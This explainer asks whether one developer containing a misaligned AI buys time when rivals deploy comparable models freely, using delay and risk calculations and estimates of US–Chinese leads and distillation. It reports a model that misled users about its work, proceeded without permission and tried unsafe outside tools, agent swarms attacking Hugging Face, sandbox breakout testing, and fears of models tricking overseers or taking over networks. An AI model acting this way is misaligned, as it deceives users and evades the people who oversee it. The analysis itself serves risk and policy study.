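# Does containing one developer's AI buy any time if its rivals do not contain theirs?

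## What is the problem with containing only one developer's AI?

The companies that build large AI models train them on text and other data, then reward them for completing tasks, and have to test them to find out what habits they have acquired. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. A developer that suspects its best model is misaligned can contain it, which means limiting the networks it can reach, the permissions it has and the people who can use it. But several companies are building models of similar ability. The frontier developers, meaning the companies that train models at or near the highest capability so far, are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the United States, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek some way behind. A limit that one of them places on its own model does not restrict the others' models.

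### Misalignment and containment

Some of the misalignment that developers have reported looks more like bad conduct at work than a hidden plan. OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times tried to use outside tools where this might be unsafe.

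Faults of that kind that are only a nuisance in a weak system could be disastrous in a strong one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* after a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He worried, without presenting a calculation, that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months one might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

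In practice containment is mostly computer security. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the arrangement the company built after July. Sandboxes, which are closed software environments, restrict a model's privileges. Virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. OpenAI then has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to find weaknesses. OpenAI says it does this because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Its training guidelines, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, distinguish containment, which limits what a model is able to do, from alignment training, which tries to change what it is disposed to do, and monitoring, which tracks what it does.

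Containment therefore does not correct the model's misalignment, so the developer still has a misaligned model if the limits fail or someone lifts them. The limits are also likely to become less effective as models improve. OpenAI took the July attack as a reason not to depend on sandboxes alone. A researcher quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) expected that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

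The usual defence of containment is that it buys time. While the limits hold, researchers can study the model, find out what went wrong in its training, and train a better one. People outside the company can repair the systems that such a model might attack. Amodei makes a similar case for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping development. He argues that extra time would have been of little use in 2023, because studying models then for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far better subjects, and he believes that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. However, his strategy depends on coordination, and a developer that contains its model when its rivals do not has no such assurance of a year or two.

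### The objection

Suppose a developer finishes a model, sees signs of misalignment and contains it, with no internet access, only a handful of users and no permission to run code outside its sandbox. Five weeks later, a rival finishes a model of about the same ability, built with similar methods and with similar faults. The rival misses the signs of misalignment or explains them away, gives the model open internet access and releases it to millions of customers. The rival's model can now do any harm that the contained model could have done.

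In this story, no one has breached the containment, and it might have held for a year. But any model with the same abilities and faults would put the public at risk, and another has now arrived almost on schedule. The lead is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and the next developer reaching it. Here the lead was five weeks, and containment delayed the harm by about as much. The rest of the year was lost because a rival deployed a comparable system without containment. This loss of time is called erosion.

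Containment costs the careful developer money, which need not concern the public much, but some of its other losses affect safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly, and a tightly restricted model is less useful for that work. He also thinks a company can do more to improve the rest of the industry's practices when it is ahead. If he is right, a cautious company that falls behind loses some of its power to make others cautious. Its later restraint would also matter less, because its model would no longer be the most capable one.

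Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors that then do the same, could make the loss larger. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the full form as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the process was starting to happen across the industry. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that if OpenAI paused for a month now, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running day and night, the same month might bring that competitor several months of progress, and the gap would keep growing. Rodriguez adds that nobody knows whether this would happen, though many experts believe it would. The same reasoning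 applies to containment, because a model that is not allowed to run experiments cannot help to build its successor.

Developers have taken the objection seriously enough to change their own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Rodriguez describes a 2025 revision to OpenAI's safety framework that allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Both companies have a commercial interest in concluding that restraint by one developer achieves little, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

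### Restricting a model, withholding it, and pausing training

People often call three different measures a pause or a slowdown. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic announced all three at the end of November 2026, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, postponing the general release of some advanced models, and limiting the internal use of one model while testing continued. Only the limit on internal use was containment. The measures apply at different points in a model's life, and they cause a developer to lose its lead in different ways.

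Containment applies to a model that already exists, and it mainly burdens research, so a company can fall behind its rivals without its customers noticing any change. Frontier developers use their best models to write code and run experiments; according to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet, then assessed the tasks one by one before letting them resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number were still waiting in mid-August. The new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed, but only for the activity it covered. OpenAI wrote that meeting the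 higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A developer that withholds a release keeps a finished model from the public but may still use it internally. OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and published them in steps between May and November, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *staged release*. The post distinguishes deployment, which can happen entirely inside a company, from release, which makes a model available to outsiders.

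Withholding a model first hurts a company's business. Rodriguez points out that while one company keeps its model back, its rivals can offer a better product and win customers, investors and the best researchers. The company's research may continue almost undisturbed, because it can still use the withheld model to help develop the next one. OpenAI, for example, hoped to train further models from the same base as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a release may therefore do little to reduce a company's technical lead, at least until the loss of revenue and staff slows its research.

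For the same reason, withholding a model from release does not necessarily contain it. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, and unreleased models carried out the July attack. An internal model may have wide permissions on the company's own systems, which few customers would give it on theirs.

A pause stops or postpones training, so it applies to a model that is unfinished or not yet begun. It directly reduces the developer's lead because the next model arrives later. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products all continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused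 AI training for two weeks* (2026). Such experiments can recover some of the lost time, as Amodei says of Anthropic's own delay in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), but by no means all of it.

When one developer contains its AI, its rivals can keep going. During OpenAI's August measures, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI paused again in September and later described the "real competitive cost" of doing so. It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

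Pauses, withheld releases and containment are easy to confuse because one tends to lead to another. When OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August, Axios observed that any future release could be delayed as well. Most of the cases from 2026 are pauses and withheld releases, so they bear on containment only indirectly. The measures also carry different risks. A developer that pauses early enough has no dangerous model for anyone to steal, but one that contains a finished model has to guard it, because a thief who copied it could immediately run it without the limits, however far behind the thief had been.

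### What the answer depends on

How much this objection reduces the value of containment depends on four things. The first is the length of the developer's lead, which determines how soon a rival can undo the delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second is how similar the rivals' models are. The objection assumes that the second model shares the first one's faults, but Amodei argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its own developer trains and examines it. The third, which matters a great deal, is what the careful developer does with the time, since a better training method or a repaired computer network can still be useful after the rival's model arrives. The fourth is whether rivals also hold back,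 which evidence, agreement or law might lead them to do. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the companies as seeing themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where each would do better if all held back but none wants to hold back alone. In his account, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

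## How much time is left once rivals are counted?

The short calculation below combines the length of the lead with the chance that a rival's system has similar faults. It is this reference's own illustration of how these quantities fit together. Its inputs are invented, so the result is not a forecast.

### When the first unrestricted system does the harm

Suppose the leader finishes a misaligned model at month 0 that would do serious harm at once if nobody restricted it. The leader's containment holds for D months. A rival finishes a comparable system L months after the leader and runs it without containment. That system is misaligned with probability q, and if it is, it does the same harm at once.

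If the rival's system turns out to be sound, containment delays the harm by the full D months. If it is misaligned, the harm comes when the containment ends or when the rival arrives, whichever is sooner, which mathematicians write as min(D, L). Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

expected delay = (1 − q) × D + q × min(D, L)

If containment would hold for 12 months and a rival is three months behind, the expected delay is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.9 months when q is 0.9, and 7.5 months when q is 0.5. The expected loss to erosion is therefore 8.1 months in the first case and 4.5 in the second. These averages combine very different outcomes. When q is 0.9, the delay is three months nine times out of ten and 12 months one time in ten.

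Expected delay in months, when containment would hold for 12:

| Rival arrives after | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 months | 7.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 6 months | 9.0 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

A commentary in Lawfare argues that a single company pausing its frontier development "would accomplish little". The same objection applies to containment, which may also buy little time. If the developer's lead (L) is one month and the probability that the rival's system is misaligned (q) is 0.9, a year of containment buys about two months. It would buy no time only if the rival's system arrived on the same day (L = 0) and was certain to be misaligned (q = 1).

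Stronger containment adds little time when rivals are close behind and probably have the same faults. As long as the lead is shorter than the time containment holds, an extra month of lead adds q months to the expected delay, while an extra month of containment adds only 1 − q. At q = 0.9, making a sandbox hold for 13 months instead of 12 adds about three days. An extra month of lead would add about 27 days, and so would lowering q from 0.9 to 0.8.

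One misaligned rival is enough to do the harm, so the number of rivals matters too. If four rivals arrive at month 3, each with an independent 0.5 probability of being misaligned, the chance that all four are aligned is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. The expected delay is then about 3.6 months, down from 7.5 with one rival. Rivals that arrive one after another shorten the delay less. With three, arriving at months 3, 6 and 9 at the same odds, the expected delay is 5.6 months.

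If the four rivals are instead so alike that they are either all misaligned or all sound, they count as one rival, and the delay stays at 7.5 months. But uniformity would probably also raise q, which weakens the case for it. Shared methods that make the rivals resemble one another probably make them resemble the leader as well, and the leader's model is misaligned. At q = 0.9, the delay is 3.9 months if the rivals are all alike and 3.0 months if they are not, so their similarity makes little difference. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right, a low q would be optimistic.

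### Delay on the calendar and time to study

A month without harm is useful only if someone does something with it. The careful developer needs time to work with its contained model before a rival runs an equivalent model uncontained. If the careful developer slows down, it can lose that time even if the date of the first harm stays the same.

Suppose the leader finishes its model six weeks late because it paused training or used its computers for security work. The rival still arrives at month 3. If the rival's system is misaligned, the first harm still comes at month 3. If it is sound, the first harm comes when the leader's containment ends, six weeks later than it would have without the delay. The delay doesn't bring the harm forward in either case, but it leaves the leader only 1.5 months with its model before the rival arrives, instead of three. In general, a delay of c months cuts the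 study time from L to L − c. If c is greater than L, the rival's system comes first, before anyone has studied anything like it.

Containment slows a developer less directly. The contained model is already finished, so the developer keeps its time to study that one. The delay comes with the next model, which the developer has to build with restricted tools. If containing each model delays its successor by six weeks and rivals lose no time, a three-month lead shrinks to six weeks for the next model and disappears for the one after that.

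The lead may last longer than this suggests if the rival has been drafting, which means advancing faster by using the leader's outputs, published methods or stolen secrets. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out the effect for two countries. Each month the follower gains a fixed amount, a, from its own research, and closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, G, by drafting. Once the leader halts, the gap narrows and there is less left to copy, so the follower depends increasingly on its own research. If u is the ratio of drafting to own research at the moment of the halt, δG/a, the follower needs ln(1 + u)/δ months to catch up, which is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times the original lead. For a follower that gets about four-fifths of its progress from drafting, that is about twice the original lead, so a six-month lead would last about 12 months after the halt.

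A leader gets this bonus only if it stops improving altogether, because if it contains a model but continues other research, its rivals still have something to follow. It gets no bonus against a rival that relies on its own research. In Gan's calculations, a follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and does no drafting catches up in 4.4 months, because it has more computing power than the leader had at the same stage. The leading American companies are probably closer to that case than to the one with heavy drafting.

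A leader can also stay ahead but have almost no time to spare. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader puts only 0.85 per cent of its computing power into making its models more capable. It stays ahead until it finishes, but by then the follower has almost caught up, and the leader could not pause for even a few weeks without being overtaken.

The loss from cutting a developer's study time from three months to six weeks depends on how fast safety research works, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a company that gave all its computing power to safety research would halve the danger from its later models every 2.9 months. At that rate, three months would cut the danger by about half and six weeks by about 30 per cent. The rate comes from fitting the scenario to other people's judgments about regulation, so these figures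 are only a rough guide to scale. They also apply only to the leader's own later models. A rival's models would be no safer unless the rival used what the leader had learned.

### When every unrestricted system adds to the risk

Many dangers build up over time rather than arriving on one day, because each unrestricted system has some chance of causing an incident in any month. A monthly-risk calculation, again with invented inputs, suits these dangers better.

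If five developers each run one unrestricted system, and each system independently has a 2 per cent chance of doing serious harm in a given month, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.98^5). If one developer contains its system completely, the risk from the other four is about 7.8 per cent. Containment therefore cuts the monthly risk by almost a fifth, even if the developer has no lead and its rivals have had equally capable systems for months.

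The gain looks modest when measured in time. With five unrestricted systems, the first incident comes after 10.4 months on average. Containing one of them for a year raises that average to 11.9 months. If the harm can recur, the five systems cause an average of 1.2 incidents a year, compared with 0.96 for the remaining four.

The developer that contains its model may well have the most capable one, and perhaps the most dangerous. If its system carried a risk of 5 per cent a month and the other four carried 2 per cent each, containment would cut the total from 12.4 per cent to 7.8 per cent. Leaks would reduce the benefit. In the original example, if containment cut one system's risk to 0.5 per cent instead of zero, the total would be 8.2 per cent.

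Proposals for regulation sometimes use the same unit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* examines how to slow development to minimise existential risk, and Gan reports that the project's example of a legal cap is a 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. If five companies each reached this cap and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 4.9 per cent a month, or about 45 per cent over a year.

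State risk is danger that builds up for as long as a system is in use. According to the forum post *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted it with step risk, the danger of moving to a new and more capable system, which Toby Ord calls transition risk. Containing a model reduces the state risk from that model, but not the step risk if its developer goes on to train a stronger one. A pause in training removes the step risk while it lasts, but the state risk from every model already in use remains.

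### Which harms fit which calculation

The attack on Hugging Face is one of the monthly risks. The damage was serious, but people noticed it and responded, and another company's agents could do something similar next month. Fraud, data theft and agents that wreck the systems they work on are much like it. Preventing such an incident at one developer is still a benefit, even if a rival has one.

The arrival calculation suits a harm that is quick and final. The clearest example is Amodei's fear of a swarm that takes over the internet. If one system had already seized so many computers that nobody could remove it, a second would add little harm, so the date of the first takeover would matter most. In that case, a close rival with the same faults can remove most of the benefit of containment.

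A misaligned system might wait for months, or try to escape several times and fail. The risk then builds up month by month, and the first success causes a catastrophe that can't be undone. The simulations in *Agreements Have a Clock* model catastrophe this way, and their results depend heavily on what happens to the rival after the leader finishes.

Gan simulates the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The leading country pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research. If the first country to finish then ends the danger from both countries' AI, for example with a defensive intervention, the pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29 per cent. If the rival instead continues its development to completion, the pause cuts the probability only from 99 per cent to 94 per cent. These percentages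 come from a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and they describe a pause by one of two countries rather than containment by a company. Gan acknowledges that the more hopeful ending is an assumption, not a result.

Slowing down at the wrong moment can raise the risk. One rule in the same simulations caps the monthly danger, which slows the leader mainly towards the end, when its models are most capable. The leader itself becomes safer, but if the rival keeps racing, the global probability of catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 per cent, because the rival catches up and two highly capable systems create danger at the same time. The six-week delay in the arrival calculation had no such effect only because harm in that calculation can occur only on arrival.

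### Defences, and what the rival learns

So far q has been the chance that the rival's system is misaligned. The chance that it is misaligned and also manages to do harm matters more to the public, and people outside the AI companies can lower that chance. Network operators can fix the flaws that such a system would exploit, and hospitals and banks can keep backups that it cannot reach. If such defences stopped a third of the harmful cases, q would fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and the expected delay would rise from 3.9 months to 6.6. The defences would have to be ready by month 3, however. This is another reason to care about study time, since the contained model may be the best available guide to what the rival's system could attack.

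Defences also help in the monthly-risk calculation. Cutting every system's risk by a third lowers the total from 9.6 per cent to 6.5 per cent without any containment, a larger reduction than containing one of the five systems. Doing both lowers it to 5.2 per cent.

The rival can also become safer by using the leader's safety research. In Gan's simulations, when the rival continues to completion and uses none of that research, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. When the rival adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the same pause lowers the probability from 94 per cent to 47 per cent.

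Some of this gain may be lost, because a developer that feels safer may go faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies competing for commercial leadership and supposes that their safety research becomes a quarter more productive. If the companies kept to the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to 63 per cent. In the model they speed up in response, so it falls only to 66 per cent.

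### What the calculations leave out

Both calculations assume that rivals have fixed schedules and habits, but real rivals would react. In Gan's model of competing companies, rivals may slow down or speed up when one company holds back, depending on how large the prize for winning is compared with what each company keeps regardless of who wins. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that slowing down against a rival that always races gives the leader "only a temporary safe interval and sacrifices the lead".

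The arrival calculation also assumes that the developer knows how long its containment will hold, which it cannot know. A thief who copied the contained model could reduce L to almost nothing overnight. The calculation also gives every harm the same weight, whenever it occurs. But a system that escapes a year from now may be much more capable than one that escapes today, or the world may be better prepared for it.

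Delay also has drawbacks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people now alive, who would miss out on any benefits advanced AI might bring while they waited, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best course is to reach a high level of capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is closer to containing a finished model than to pausing its training. But he adds in the abstract that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good".

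According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a developer should keep waiting to deploy as long as each extra month raises the chance of a safe deployment by a larger fraction than the background risk of extinction in that month. If the danger of deployment falls by 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the developer should deploy once the danger has fallen to about 1 per cent.

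Four unrestricted rivals at 2 per cent each would add 7.8 per cent a month to the background risk, and few research programmes could improve the odds that fast for long. By this rule the careful developer should soon stop waiting and release its model, but the rule holds only if a successful deployment ends the background danger. If releasing the leader's model would not stop the other four, their risk is the same whether the leader waits or not, so it is no reason to hurry.

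## How long are the leads, and does holding a model back shorten them?

The calculations so far used invented leads. Estimates of real leads vary mainly with the rival chosen for comparison. If only one developer contains its model, its nearest rival matters most, and that rival is almost certainly another American company. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In November 2026 he wrote, in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He gives no method for either figure. He knows what his own company has not released, but presumably has to guess at what OpenAI and Google are holding back.

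### Time at the top and time ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch's count, the top place on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A stay at the top measures only how long another company took to publish something with a higher score, so the median doesn't show that the leader was seven weeks ahead.

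In July 2025, for example, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 and took first place from OpenAI's o3, which had scored 146.8. OpenAI retook the lead 29 days later with GPT-5, which scored 150. Grok 4's margin over o3 was 0.7 points, but the uncertainty range around each score was more than four points wide. The top score rose by about a point a month between April and November that year, so the margin, if real, was worth about three weeks of progress. OpenAI must also have been far along in developing GPT-5 when Grok 4 came out, so xAI may never have been ahead.

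Time in first place can also understate a lead, because a company can lose first place while using a much better model internally. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, which outsiders miss if they go by release dates. For containment, the relevant date is when a rival starts running a comparable model without limits, whether or not customers can use it. A developer that judges its American rivals by their releases could believe it is two months ahead when it is already behind one of them.

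### How far behind are the Chinese developers?

Researchers have measured the Chinese lag more carefully. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model then available and finds when the best American model last scored that low, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. By December 2025, when the data end, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was then eight months old.

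A lag of this kind is the age of an American model when a Chinese developer matches it, whereas the current lead is the time Chinese developers will take to match the newest American model. The two are equal only while both sides keep the same pace. If Chinese developers slow down, the lead is longer than the latest measured lag.

Most later estimates are close to Epoch's seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives three to six months, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* puts Chinese equivalents roughly four to six months behind each American launch. ChinaTalk accepts Epoch's figure for public models but would add two months, because American companies hold models back while Chinese ones tend to rush them out.

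Because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), Epoch finds that the lag of open-weight models closely resembles that of Chinese models. Mozilla estimated the open-weight lag at three to six months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can contain it, including the company that made it.

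Individual releases can make the lag look shorter than it is. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding, such as building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described America's commanding lead as gone. But a joint assessment by the American and British governments put the model about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to an expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations.

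Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index soon after its release, and ninth by mid-September. It fell because American companies released several better models in those two months, some of which they were probably already testing in July. The ranks do not measure how many months apart the models are.

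The lead may also differ between abilities, and coding and hacking matter most for safety. ChinaTalk believes Chinese developers are closest to the frontier in agentic coding, where a model plans, writes and tests software by itself. The government assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that this strength had not yet fully carried over to cyberattacks. A developer worried about a model that could take over computer networks should therefore estimate its lead in hacking and treat a general index as a rough guide.

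### How a follower drafts

In September, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead, in a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. This treats the lead as a fixed amount of time that slowing down uses up. But part of a follower's speed comes from what ChinaTalk calls drafting, after the way a cyclist rides close behind another to reduce wind resistance.

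Distillation is the channel with the most evidence. A developer asks a rival's model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, writes that this can pass skills from a large model to a small one "with minimal performance loss". Much of the saving comes from skipping reinforcement learning, which now takes more than half of American companies' computing power, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. The follower's model can start from the solutions the American model found.

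The copies can come close to the original model's performance but still fall short of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews experiments in which the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. A copy with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Epoch's reviewer guesses, on what he calls patchy evidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broad abilities with several times less computing power. He adds that some copies do well on the tests they were trained towards and worse on everything else, so tests may understate how far the copies lag.

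Chinese developers appear to distil American models on a huge scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with its Claude models by three Chinese companies, 13 million of them by MiniMax, whose campaign focused on agentic coding. By September it had counted more than 180 million messages from five companies over five months. These are Anthropic's own figures, and China denies that its developers extract capabilities from American models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* provides stronger independent evidence that the practice is common, from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. According to the same report, Chinese officials defended distillation to American officials as a standard technique. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics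 of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the same defence.

Rivals can also catch up without access to the leader's model. Frontier developers pay high prices for new datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (the practice tasks on which models train), and the sellers often offer them to more buyers at much lower prices some months later. Methods also spread when researchers publish them, change employers or talk at parties. Sometimes rivals only need to know that something can be done. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

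But copying takes time. Epoch's reviewer points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Knowledge also flows from followers to leaders, especially when the followers publish their models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his AI division to stop distilling other companies' models because, in a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, distillation would at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to overtake.

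### What drafting is worth in months

ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not distill American models. The larger figure rests on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even when the Institute counts what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. The Institute estimates from evidence such as the R1 experiments that distillation shortens the lead by about six and a half months, or half.

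According to 80,000 Hours, closing half the gap in this way is like giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips. The figures fit together if each doubling of relative computing power is worth the same amount of time. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so one doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4, or about three and a quarter months, and a fourfold gain from distillation is worth six and a half. The same conversion gives leads for other ratios:

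| American computing power for each unit of Chinese | Lead without drafting, in months |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13 |
| 8 | 9.8 |
| 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 |

The 5.3 comes from national shares. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14 per cent. At that ratio, computing power alone would explain a lead of almost eight months, and distillation would have to account for only about a month of Chinese progress. The sixteenfold figure is probably the better one here, since individual companies train the models, but the choice clearly affects the result.

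It is also sensitive to uncounted chips. The White House has said that Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand and illicitly obtained data to train Kimi K3. If Chinese developers have more computing power than the Institute assumed, less of their progress is due to copying.

Subtracting six and a half months from 13 gives the lag that Epoch and others measure, which lends the estimate some support. But the estimate does not account for any gain from cheaper datasets, published methods and stolen secrets, which ChinaTalk also counts as drafting. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that the total gain is somewhat larger than six and a half months. If its two extra months for unreleased models are also right, China would be more than 15 months behind without drafting. The figure of 13 to 14 months is therefore rough even on ChinaTalk's own assumptions.

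Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates a similar proportion, with the gap almost doubling if there were no distillation. Others are more doubtful that anyone can isolate its effect. War on the Rocks calls calculating an exact figure "a complex exercise" because so many other factors contribute, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict it. On present evidence, distillation seems likely to narrow the gap by several months, though the effect could easily be three months or nine.

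### Holding back a model or giving up computing power

If drafting, or learning from the leader's released models, is worth several months, then which kind of restraint the leader chooses matters a great deal. Suppose the American companies finish their models on schedule and keep using them internally, but release each one six months later than they do now. The Chinese companies then have to learn from models that are six months older. ChinaTalk reasons that if drafting is worth about six months to the Chinese companies, they lose about that much progress, and the balance between the two sides hardly changes.

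With new American models hidden, the public would probably think at first that the lead had shrunk. The best American model on sale would be six months old, so a Chinese lag of seven months would look like one month, though the real lead would be as long as before. The direct effect of withholding would be to lengthen the real lead if the Chinese companies depended on American outputs, because their next models would come out late, and to leave it unchanged if they didn't depend on them at all. Lost revenue may still shorten it later.

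Limits on computing power do shorten the lead, because they slow the leader down. Distillation effectively reduces the American advantage in computing power from 16:1 to 4:1, which amounts to a lead of six and a half months. If the American companies gave up half their computing power, the ratio would fall to 2:1 and the lead to about three months, though only gradually, as new models replaced existing ones. If they gave up three quarters, the lead would disappear.

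ChinaTalk concludes that significant restrictions of this kind would erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. These figures support that conclusion for moderate cuts. Followers would also have less to copy from a slower leader.

Containment falls between these cases. A contained model has few users, so rivals cannot distil it, just as they cannot distil a withheld one. But its own developer cannot use it freely for research either, and without that internal use there is much less basis for ChinaTalk's hope that release delays might even widen the gap. The extra computing looks bearable. Even if OpenAI's 20 per cent overhead for monitoring applied to everything the company did, it would set the company back by less than a month on the same conversion. Waiting for approval of individual experiments may well cause a longer delay.

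### When the rival is another American company

ChinaTalk's argument is about all the leading American companies acting together, and about followers who have much less computing power. It is considerably weaker when applied to one company acting alone.

If only Anthropic withheld its best model, Chinese developers could distil OpenAI's or Google's. They would lose, at most, the time until one of those companies released something comparable. A model is often valuable as a teacher only for a while. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that Claude was an unusually good source of agentic skills in early 2026, but predicts that this advantage will fade over the following months, as it did in mathematics, where there are now plenty of models to learn from. Because American companies are a few months apart, one company withholding a release might slow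 its Chinese followers by weeks.

The American rivals would hardly slow down. They have enough computing power to do their own reinforcement learning, so they need the leader's outputs much less. They may also gain from its published methods and from researchers who change jobs, but withholding a model would not stop either. ChinaTalk argues that revenue lost by American companies would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. That is reassuring if all the American companies hold back, but if only one does, its customers can switch to another American model.

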